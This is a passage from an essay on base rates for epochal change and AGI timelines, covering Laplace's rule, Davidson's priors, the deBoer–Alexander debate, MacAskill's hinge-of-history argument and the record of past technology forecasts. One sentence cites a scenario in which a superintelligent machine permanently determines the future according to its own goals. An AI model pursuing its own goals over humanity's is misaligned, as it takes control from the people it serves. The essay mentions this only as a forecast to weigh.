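Another method starts from repeated attempts. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession, as the philosopher of science Norton sets it out, applies when something has happened s times in n trials:

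chance that it happens next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the proportion of successes after adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. Without them, someone who has seen three sunrises would be certain of a fourth.

For AI, Davidson first applied the rule to the 64 years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2020. With no successes in 64 trials, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. To get the chance for the 16 years to 2036, he multiplied together the chances of failing each year:

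65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

That leaves a 20 percent chance of success. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Under the rule, only past failures lower the probability, and in 1956 there had not been any. The result also depends on how long each trial lasts. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years is 83 percent, and with monthly trials it is 99 percent.

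Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, correct the dependence on trial length. If n events have occurred in a period T, the chance of at least one more in a further period t is

1 − (1 + t/T)^(−n)

With two events in 16 doublings and 2.1 more doublings to come, this formula gives a probability of 22 percent, close to the 23 percent from the Poisson formula. Counting one imaginary event when none has occurred turns the formula into Gott's rule. This method and Gott's rule are therefore closely related, so agreement between them is not independent support for either.

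### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced the 50 percent with a lower starting figure, the first-trial probability. If this is 1 in N, and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n) in his main version. He preferred 1 in 300, so 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. This gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

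In this version, the failure to build AGI so far matters less than many people expect. Someone who initially thought AGI might well take 300 years learns little from the first 64 years without it. A very low forecast must therefore come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take many centuries.

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
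|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a cautious estimate, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

The third class uses the history of epochal change directly. Davidson assumed that two transformative events had occurred, and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. This gave a 1 in 130 chance of a transformative event each year, which is a ceiling for AGI because AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society. At that rate, the chance over 50 years would be about 32 percent. This is higher than the 23 percent from the doublings clock, but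 much closer to it than to the 0.8 percent from calendar years.

He then tried other definitions of a trial, including a 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done and a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
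|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column is higher because starting the count in 2000 ignores the earlier failures. In his central case, Davidson put 10 percent of the weight on AGI being impossible and split the rest equally among the definitions of a trial. His overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

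These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson had calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall to 4.6 percent, and by December 2026 nobody had built AGI as he defines it. But spending on computing had grown faster than in his cautious case. That case allowed for the largest training run to cost $100 million by 2036, compared with $1 billion in his central case and $100 billion in his high case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

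Most forecasters revised their estimates in the opposite direction from Davidson's formula. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to forecasts from 2022 because they came before ChatGPT, which dramatically shortened the expected time until AGI. The formula uses only whether AGI exists yet, so it counts a year of rapid progress as a failure, just like a year of no progress. Davidson knew this and meant his estimate to be a starting point, to be combined with evidence about what AI systems could do. There is now so much of that evidence that the starting point matters much less than it did in 2021.

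### The burden of proof

Karnofsky suggests that when people find a forecast too wild to take seriously, they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at the matter that gives it a very low starting probability. For example, college has existed for hundreds of years without becoming obsolete, so someone who predicts that it will be obsolete in ten years has to explain why those years would be different.

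Karnofsky estimated a more than 10 percent chance of AI powerful enough to automate scientific and technological progress by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In defending these estimates, he considered several ways of looking at AI and concluded that none of them created an enormous burden of proof.

One objection was that researchers had tried for decades and failed. Karnofsky answered by citing Davidson's report, in which the coming decades account for a large share of all the effort ever made. (The report is not independent of Karnofsky, since Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation Karnofsky then co-led.) Another objection was that the world economy had grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky found this reasonable, especially as a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036, but he answered that growth has sped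 up enormously over the longer run, so a further acceleration is plausible.

We can measure the burden with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The table shows the ratio needed to raise each 50-year estimate to an even chance.

| Starting point | Starting chance | Likelihood ratio needed |
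|---|---|---|
| 300,000 calendar years | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 12,000 calendar years | 0.8% | 120 |
| Births | About 10% | 8.5 |
| Gott's rule | 17% | 5 |
| Doublings of output | 23% | 3.3 |

Two people could therefore agree on how strong the evidence about AI is and still disagree about what to expect. If the evidence were ten times more likely in a world on the verge of an epochal change than in one that is not, someone who starts from doublings would put the probability of such a change at 75 percent, while someone who starts from 12,000 calendar years would put it at only 8 percent.

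A forecaster who is unsure which clock is right should average the results, weighted by confidence in each clock. With 90 percent confidence in the 12,000-year clock and 10 percent in doublings, the starting chance is about 3 percent, nearly four times the chance from calendar years alone. A sceptic would have to be more than 99 percent sure that calendar years are the right clock to keep the average below 1 percent. This is a good reason to think Karnofsky is right to doubt very low priors.

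But averaging can also be abused. Anyone can invent a clock that makes an epochal change nearly certain, and giving it 10 percent weight would add almost ten percentage points to the forecast. Each clock needs a reason behind it and must pass a check against the past, which the clock that counts research hours fails.

### Choosing a reference class

A more basic objection to all these calculations is that the result depends largely on the choice of reference class. The average gap between Perez's revolutions implies a 63 percent chance of another within 50 years, while counting only farming and industry over 12,000 years implies a 0.8 percent chance. To choose between these figures, a forecaster must first decide whether AI will bring a change on the scale of the microprocessor or of farming, which is much of what forecasters disagree about.

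Davidson's classes have the same problem. He calls the first-trial probability the most important input to his forecast and a highly subjective one, and he considered values from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, a 60-fold range. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. The reply there, that the result depends mostly on the choice of reference classes, is a fair defence of the mathematics but concedes the main objection.

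Part of the objection is easy to answer, because Perez's figure and the figure for growth modes are probabilities of different events and could both be right. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by stating the size of the change before they choose the past cases. Perez's revolutions are the wrong class for a change in the world economy's growth rate, since none of the last four clearly produced such a change.

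The remaining problem is harder to solve, because a reference class strict enough to match the question contains only two events, and larger classes match it less well. Davidson responded by using several imperfect classes and giving more weight to those that resembled AGI more closely. This at least shows other people which judgements they would have to change to get a different answer. The judgements are still subjective, though, and a sceptic who weights the same classes differently can reach a much lower figure without making an arithmetic error.

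## Whether living through an epochal change is unusual

Some sceptics try to avoid choosing a reference class by starting from a single human life. They argue that most people in history died without seeing an epochal change, so anyone who expects to see one must expect to be unusual. In 2024, deBoer used this argument against forecasts about AI. Philosophers have debated a grander version of it, about whether ours is the most important time there will ever be.

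### One lifetime in 300,000 years

deBoer addresses the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who believes AI will soon bring the most consequential revolution in history. Our species is about 250,000 years old. deBoer adds a cautious 50,000 years for its future and supposes that Harari lives to 100. He puts Harari's share of human existence at 0.33 percent, but the correct figure is ten times smaller:

100 / 300,000 = 0.033%

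The slip weakens his case, since the smaller number makes a special lifetime look even less likely. He concludes that commentators should start by assuming they do not live in a particularly important period. He calls this the Temporal Copernican Principle, after the assumption in cosmology that Earth has no privileged place in the universe. He grants that some periods are special but says that anyone who thinks they live in one needs extraordinary evidence.

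deBoer's own view of history is awkward for the principle. He believes technology transformed human life between about 1830 and 1970. Those 140 years are less than 0.05 percent of his 300,000, so someone who applied the principle in 1900 would have started out almost certain that no such transformation was under way.

The comparison with cosmology is also shaky. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, point out that astronomers can say what a typical place is because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. Nobody can average over time like this, since most of it hasn't happened yet and the future need not resemble the past. They compare people who assume that the present is typical to someone who stops watching a football match at half-time because the score seems typical enough. They also warn against the opposite belief, that one's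 own times matter most. If they are right, we don't know how typical the present is.

### Alexander's three ways of counting

deBoer named Alexander among the people who ignore the principle. Alexander's reply starts with a check against history. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when Soviet computers falsely reported an American missile attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe them. That was within deBoer's lifetime, which would be a remarkable coincidence if such dangers were spread evenly over 300,000 years. Alexander picked the example knowing how it would come out, but his reasoning is sound, because nobody could have started a nuclear war in 184,500 BC.

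He then distinguishes three kinds of event by what makes them more likely.

| What the events are spread evenly over | Alexander's example | Share in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The biggest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
| People | The life of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention so far | About 15% |

The 7 percent is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today. deBoer mentions the same figure to show that it is lower than many people think, but it is still about 200 times his headline number.

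The third share depends on how we measure progress. World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two-thirds of all growth in output has happened during his life. But on that measure, a slightly better tractor today could count for more than the invention of farming. Alexander therefore prefers a logarithmic measure, which gives every doubling equal weight and lowers the share to 20 percent. With total factor productivity instead of output, he gets about 35 percent on the ordinary measure and 15 percent on the logarithmic one, and he settles on 15 percent.

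That is his estimate of the chance that the single most important advance so far falls within a given modern lifetime. Changes on the scale of farming and industry have happened twice, so he doubles it to about 30 percent. (Doubling counts the case of two changes in one lifetime twice, but correcting for this only lowers the figure to 28 percent.)

The 20 percent for output looks too high. A tripling of output is about 1.6 doublings. If that is a fifth of all progress, the total is only eight doublings, which in Roodman's series go back to roughly the sixteenth century. Farming, one of the two changes Alexander counts, began thousands of years earlier. Over Roodman's whole series, which starts in 10,000 BC, deBoer's lifetime contains about 10 percent of the doublings, so the chance that it includes at least one of the two changes is 19 percent. Including Hanson's hunting era lowers that chance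 to about 12 percent. Productivity figures have the same weakness, because no series reaches back to the first farmers.

The chance of a third change like farming or industry depends on how much growth is still to come, as it does on the doublings clock. A share of past progress can't serve as a forecast either, because we already know that neither farming nor industry began during deBoer's life. If output only doubles over the next 43 years, instead of tripling as it did over the last 43, the 19 percent falls to about 12. deBoer's evidence that growth has slowed since 1970 is therefore a good reason to expect fewer opportunities for an epochal change, but not a reason to go back to counting calendar years.

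Alexander acknowledges that he mixes whole lifetimes with lifetimes so far, and thinks this could change his results by a factor of two or three. Even if his estimate were three times too high, the corrected figure would still be hundreds of times deBoer's.

He also argues that a low prior need not matter much. The chance that a random person is born in Los Angeles is only 0.05 percent, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. Strong enough evidence can outweigh any prior, including his own 30 percent. But the evidence about AI is harder to interpret than the Hollywood sign, so the prior still matters.

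deBoer has since challenged Alexander to a bet. As Kling reports in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer wagers that the economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output and wages. The stake is $5,000, according to a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten. The result will say something about forecasts of rapid disruption by AI, but very little about the principle. If a change on the scale of industry has a steady 30 percent chance of arriving in an 80-year life, its chance of arriving in any three years is only 1.3 percent.

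### The most influential time ever

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", because people may soon either destroy themselves or spread through the galaxy. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) makes this claim precise enough to assess. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a given amount of resources directly, rather than investing them for later. The hinge claim is that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

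MacAskill chose this definition of influence to help altruists decide whether to give now or later. Money invested at 5 percent a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it today makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good. Influence in this sense also requires knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it was not influential.

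His first argument is about base rates. If people settle even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people may still be born. Before looking at any evidence, we should give ourselves the same chance as anyone else of being among the million most influential, which is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, compared with about 3 for a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance.

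Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet we believe almost any order when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim, that we live at the most influential time ever, is "fishy" in the same way, and that people who reach this conclusion have probably made a mistake.

MacAskill (2019) made an earlier, numerical version of the argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* People in the early years of Christianity, during the Reformation or in the world wars might all have had seemingly good evidence that they lived at the most influential time. If people see such evidence in even one in a hundred of the centuries that are not the most influential, its likelihood ratio is at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.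 After weighing everything, MacAskill put the probability that we live at the most influential time between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called that range made-up and unstable.

MacAskill's second argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. We would rather they had saved money for us to spend than tried to improve the distant future directly. The same holds, less clearly, for someone in 1920 or 1970, who knew less than we do about the risks of new technology. Since knowledge and moral understanding should keep improving, people in future centuries will probably be more influential than we are.

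### Mogensen and Ord on the prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

Suppose instead that the size of the future population is uncertain. MacAskill's rule is that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all the people who ever live. Mogensen accepts the rule for the sake of argument and shows that it no longer gives a tiny prior. Take an imaginary species with a 10 percent chance of having 10 members in total and a 90 percent chance of having 1,000. The average is 901, so one might think each member has a 1 in 901 chance of being the most influential. The right calculation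 averages the chances, not the populations:

10% × 1/10 + 90% × 1/1,000 = 1.09%

That probability is about ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the population is small. In the human case, Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. The prior for being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a populated galaxy. It is still small mostly because a million people are a small part of 7.7 billion. For centuries instead of individuals, a 10 percent chance that this century is the last gives at least a 10 percent chance that it is the most influential one left.

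Mogensen also finds a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. The inductive argument relies on our being more influential than everyone before us. About 100 billion people have lived, so by the base-rate argument the chance that we are among the million most influential of them should be at most 1 in 100,000. Yet MacAskill accepts that we are more influential than past people on fairly ordinary historical evidence, and it is hard to see why similar evidence about the future should count for so little. The upward trend in the inductive argument also gives no reason to prefer investing to direct spending, or vice versa, if the returns to both have risen together.

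The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on MacAskill's 2019 post, rejects spreading the prior evenly over all future centuries. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by one set of values, can happen only once. If such an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each century if it hasn't already happened, the chance that it happens in the first century is 10 percent, in the second 9 percent, and in the third 8.1 percent. Earlier centuries should therefore have a higher prior.

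When the chance per century is unknown, Ord uses Laplace's rule or a close variant. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without an event of this kind, so the chance for the next century is 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4,000 with the version he prefers. He prefers to count lives instead of years, since he estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the chance to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40.

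MacAskill replied that Ord was estimating the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while he himself was estimating the chance that we are among the most influential people ever. He argued that Laplace's rule gives badly wrong answers for the second kind of claim. Under that rule, the first person ever to live would have to put even odds on being the strongest human of all time, despite expecting billions of successors. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method implies that extinction this century is almost impossible.

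Ord is right that the result depends mostly on the choice of prior. Someone who gives Ord's prior of 1 in 20 a tenth of the weight, and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 the rest, ends up with about 0.5 percent, 500 times MacAskill's prior. But MacAskill is right about the mismatch, which matters even more for forecasts of technology.

### Many centuries can have an epochal change

Only one century can be the most influential ever, but many can contain an epochal change. If a civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries and one in ten contains an epochal change, a century picked at random has a 10 percent chance of containing such a change and a 0.01 percent chance of being the most influential. If the civilisation lasts a hundred times longer, the chance of being the most influential falls to 0.0001 percent, while the chance of containing an epochal change stays at 10 percent. The vast future that makes MacAskill's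 prior so low therefore has no bearing on how often technology transforms an economy.

Either property can also occur without the other. The first farmers lived through an epochal change, but they knew far too little to be influential in MacAskill's sense. He lists the delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 among people who may have been very influential, though any such influence did not come from a new technology.

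MacAskill's argument does apply to some forecasts about AI. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, have described a scenario in which a machine far more intelligent than people permanently determines the future according to its own goals or its owners'. MacAskill notes that anyone who finds the hinge claim too improbable must also reject this scenario. But a forecaster who expects AI to double or triple economic growth, with other large changes to follow in later centuries, isn't making the hinge claim.

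In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky, who popularised that phrase, says there is a really good chance that this is the most important century, or at least that it ranks very high. The weaker claim needs much less evidence, although ranking near the top of a very long list is still a bold claim.

### Growth that cannot last

The present is an unusual period for economic growth, whatever we think about AI. Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that such growth cannot last. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year, slower than its recent pace, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Nobody could get beyond our galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

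So growth at this rate can last for at most about 82 more centuries, unless long declines interrupt it. This makes ours one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold a century, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Some readers replied that growth need not use more materials, because people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky answers them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already allowed that technology might somehow support whole economies on single atoms, but only by changing life more than all of history has so far. That would hardly be a continuation of normal life, so the objection doesn't show that the present is typical.

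MacAskill accepts the same point about growth, which he credits to Hanson, and calls it the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, he says, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. He adds that this doesn't single out the present century. Ten percent spread evenly over a hundred centuries is 0.1 percent each.

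Timing is the weak point of Karnofsky's argument as well. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky imagines a reader objecting that the matter can wait a few thousand years, which is a reasonable objection. If today's growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2 percent. It might also end in stagnation or collapse. The limit on growth shows that the current pattern must end and that deBoer's "ordinary" present is a rare kind of period, but a forecast that growth will soon accelerate needs other evidence.

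### Living "outside of history"

The economist Tyler Cowen starts from the same decades of slow change as deBoer but reaches the opposite conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominating much of the world and no truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is now bringing such change, and that hardly anyone is ready for it.

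The Hudson Institute describes Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* as an account of a temporary slowdown, which he believed was coming to an end by 2020.

Cowen and deBoer disagree about what counts as normal. A few decades without radical change are ordinary compared with 300,000 years of human life, but unusual compared with the two centuries before 1970. Cowen's "bubble" without radical change is also mostly Western, since daily life in much of Asia changed most after 1970.

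If Cowen is right about the bubble, many people's intuitions about AI come from an unrepresentative sample. They have only seen slow change, so they expect more of it. This makes it harder to confidently dismiss an epochal change, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Cowen says that people at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had no real idea what would follow, and he recommends "radical agnosticism" about where AI leads.

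### Is there a bias towards one's own time?

deBoer has a psychological explanation for forecasts of transformation. He thinks people overrate their own era because they want to be important themselves, and he calls this tendency presentism, nearly universal and very strong. That is a claim about how people think, and it needs evidence like any other. The evidence so far is suggestive and mostly indirect.

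The most relevant study, described in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), compares judgements made at the time with those of later historians. The historian Matthew Connelly, the social scientist Duncan Watts and their colleagues scored two million American diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 by how important each had seemed when sent, using signs such as urgency and secrecy. They then checked which cables historians had chosen, decades later, for a collection of the most important 0.1 percent. The highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the errors were cables that had seemed important and turned out not to be, a pattern in which Connelly sees "a kind of narcissism of the present".

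The diplomats' sense of importance had some predictive value. The cables they treated as important had about a 4 percent chance of making the collection, some forty times the average of one in a thousand. Even an unbiased judge is bound to produce more false alarms than hits when looking for something so rare. Also, calling a cable urgent means that it needs a quick answer, which is different from predicting that it will enter the history books. The study is good evidence that historical importance is hard to foresee, but weaker evidence that people systematically exaggerate the importance of their own times.

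*Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares written reports of droughts and floods in northern China from 1470 to 1900 with evidence from tree rings. The people who wrote the reports seem to have judged an event's severity against roughly the previous 20 to 40 years rather than the long-run record. A moderate drought could therefore look historic after a calm generation, and an exceptional drought could look ordinary after a turbulent one. Someone used to rapid technological change might underrate it for the same reason.

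The evidence that people overrate their own group is clearer. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes an experiment in which Americans estimated how much three states, including their own, had contributed to the country's history. The more facts people could recall about their home state compared with the others, the more they exaggerated its role. Recent events are also easier to recall than distant ones, so the same mechanism could well produce presentism. But the experiment compared places, and the effect may not be equally large for periods.

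Even a strong bias would only make people's impressions less informative. If every generation feels that it lives at a turning point, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should neither raise nor lower our estimate. The bias also has no effect on evidence that doesn't depend on impressions, such as growth rates.

Famous examples of the bias can be misleading too. MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC, as someone who overrated his own time. Li Si urged the king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". But Qin did conquer them, in 221 BC, and emperors ruled in China, with interruptions, until 1912.

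## How earlier claims of an imminent transformation turned out

People have often claimed that technology was about to transform society, and many of those claims are now old enough to check. They form another possible reference class, and the share that came true is a base rate for judging the next such claim.

### Scored forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for a baffling mistake. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated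 included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Forecast accuracy varied widely by field. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) gives a success rate of about 80 percent for computers and communication, and 50 percent or less for each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health and defence. Fye and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the data did not show why.

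Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share of the innovations to arrive by 2000. If so, they were right only half as often as they expected.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked a broader sample of forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins's team could determine the outcomes of 435. To count as successful, most had to come true within a margin of 30 percent of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1970 for 1990 had to come true between 1984 and 1996. By this test, 35 percent succeeded, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for ten years ahead.

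| Main forecasting methods | Forecasts checked | Documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 3 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 1 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 5 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 4 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 1 | 16% |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the research institute RAND, so the difference may reflect that study's choice of questions. Fye and colleagues found that expert opinion was best for predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

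Mullins also found that forecasters put events too early about as often as too late. They may still have been too optimistic, because the comparison includes only events that eventually happened. It leaves out forecasts of things that never happened, such as human hibernation.

Karnofsky commissioned a similar check on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they were famous for their science fiction and not for successful predictions. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that, for predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he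 wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly a foot or two above the road.

These percentages are good evidence that thoughtful people can make interesting predictions that come true, but weaker evidence about timing, because most of the writers' predictions had no date and Arb had to assume one.

Results also depend on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, but the blogger Dan Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent. The difficulty of the predictions also affects the results. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, which Luu attributes to Caplan's habit of betting against other people's rash claims. A hit rate of 40 percent could therefore be impressive or poor, depending on what the forecaster tried to predict.

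### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, 15 of which had already failed. About a third of the 95 gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career.

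Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced the error to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016).

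Armstrong also found that AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. This may be because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

The fifteen failed predictions add little to the fact that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, because they were all about the same event. If it arrives in 2035, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed, however many were made.

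### The automation alarm of the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) believed that computers combined with self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", would change production as much as the shift from farming to industry had. The committee also argued that such changes were spreading faster. Farming had taken centuries to replace hunting and gathering, and knowledge of industrial methods had reached most of the world in under 200 years, but the effects of cybernation were visible across the industrial world almost at once.

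The committee believed that jobs were already disappearing and warned that private employers might soon create hardly any new ones. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Its evidence was that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent.

That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission reported no sharp break in technical progress and expected none in the next decade. Outside farming, output per hour had grown by 2.5 percent a year since the Second World War, compared with 2 percent before it. The commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand.

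Events supported the commission. After tax cuts and other measures to raise demand, unemployment fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) gives 3.8 percent for February 1966, when the commission reported. Spending on the Vietnam War helped, but if machines had made millions of workers unnecessary, they should not have found jobs so quickly when demand rose.

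A 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books added evidence from the federal government, a heavy user of computers. A survey of 1.3 million employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years. Most moved to other jobs at the same level, and at most about 33 lost their jobs altogether.

Computers spread through the economy as expected, but American productivity growth slowed after 1970, the opposite of what the committee had predicted. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel even blamed the loss of factory jobs partly on the slow adoption of new technology, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

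### Nuclear power and the internet

According to the New York Review of Books essay, predictions of cheap atomic energy were widespread in 1946 and 1947, but nuclear power was only just becoming competitive with coal in 1965. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that his listeners' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1960 Clarke imagined that factories might use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century.

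Nuclear power became a large industry, supplying about 17 percent of the world's electricity at its peak in the 1990s. But it never became cheap enough to transform the economy, because reactors are expensive to build, even though their fuel costs little.

With both nuclear power and automation, forecasters were right that the technology would spread but wrong about what it would do. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar pattern in older American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A claim that an epochal change is coming is a prediction about effects, so it is of the less reliable kind.

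Some internet forecasts of the 1990s did much better. In memos written between 1993 and 1995, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system. Luu thinks they succeeded because they understood the technology in detail. But Luu picked the memos from memory, knowing how things had turned out, and the memos gave no clear dates.

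Investors correctly saw that the internet would be important but expected profits from it far too soon. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The productivity boom from computers also ended, disappointing hopes for a "new economy" of permanently faster growth.

In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) warned during the boom that progress in electronics might be misleading people about the pace of change elsewhere. Later productivity figures largely support that warning, even though the internet went on to change how billions of people communicate, shop and work.

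### Transformations that people missed

People have also failed to recognise large changes already under way. In 1798, almost 30 years after Watt patented his steam engine, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep pressing against the food supply. David Ricardo expected the rising cost of growing food on poorer land to reduce profits until growth stopped. In 1848 John Stuart Mill still thought rich countries were always close to a "stationary state", and he doubted that machines had yet lightened anyone's daily work.

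Malthus and Ricardo's mistake was understandable, because their theories described most of earlier history fairly well and steam had not yet raised productivity much. Mill's was less so, because railways were spreading across Britain by 1848. All three cases show that a theory that fits thousands of years of evidence can fail when conditions change.

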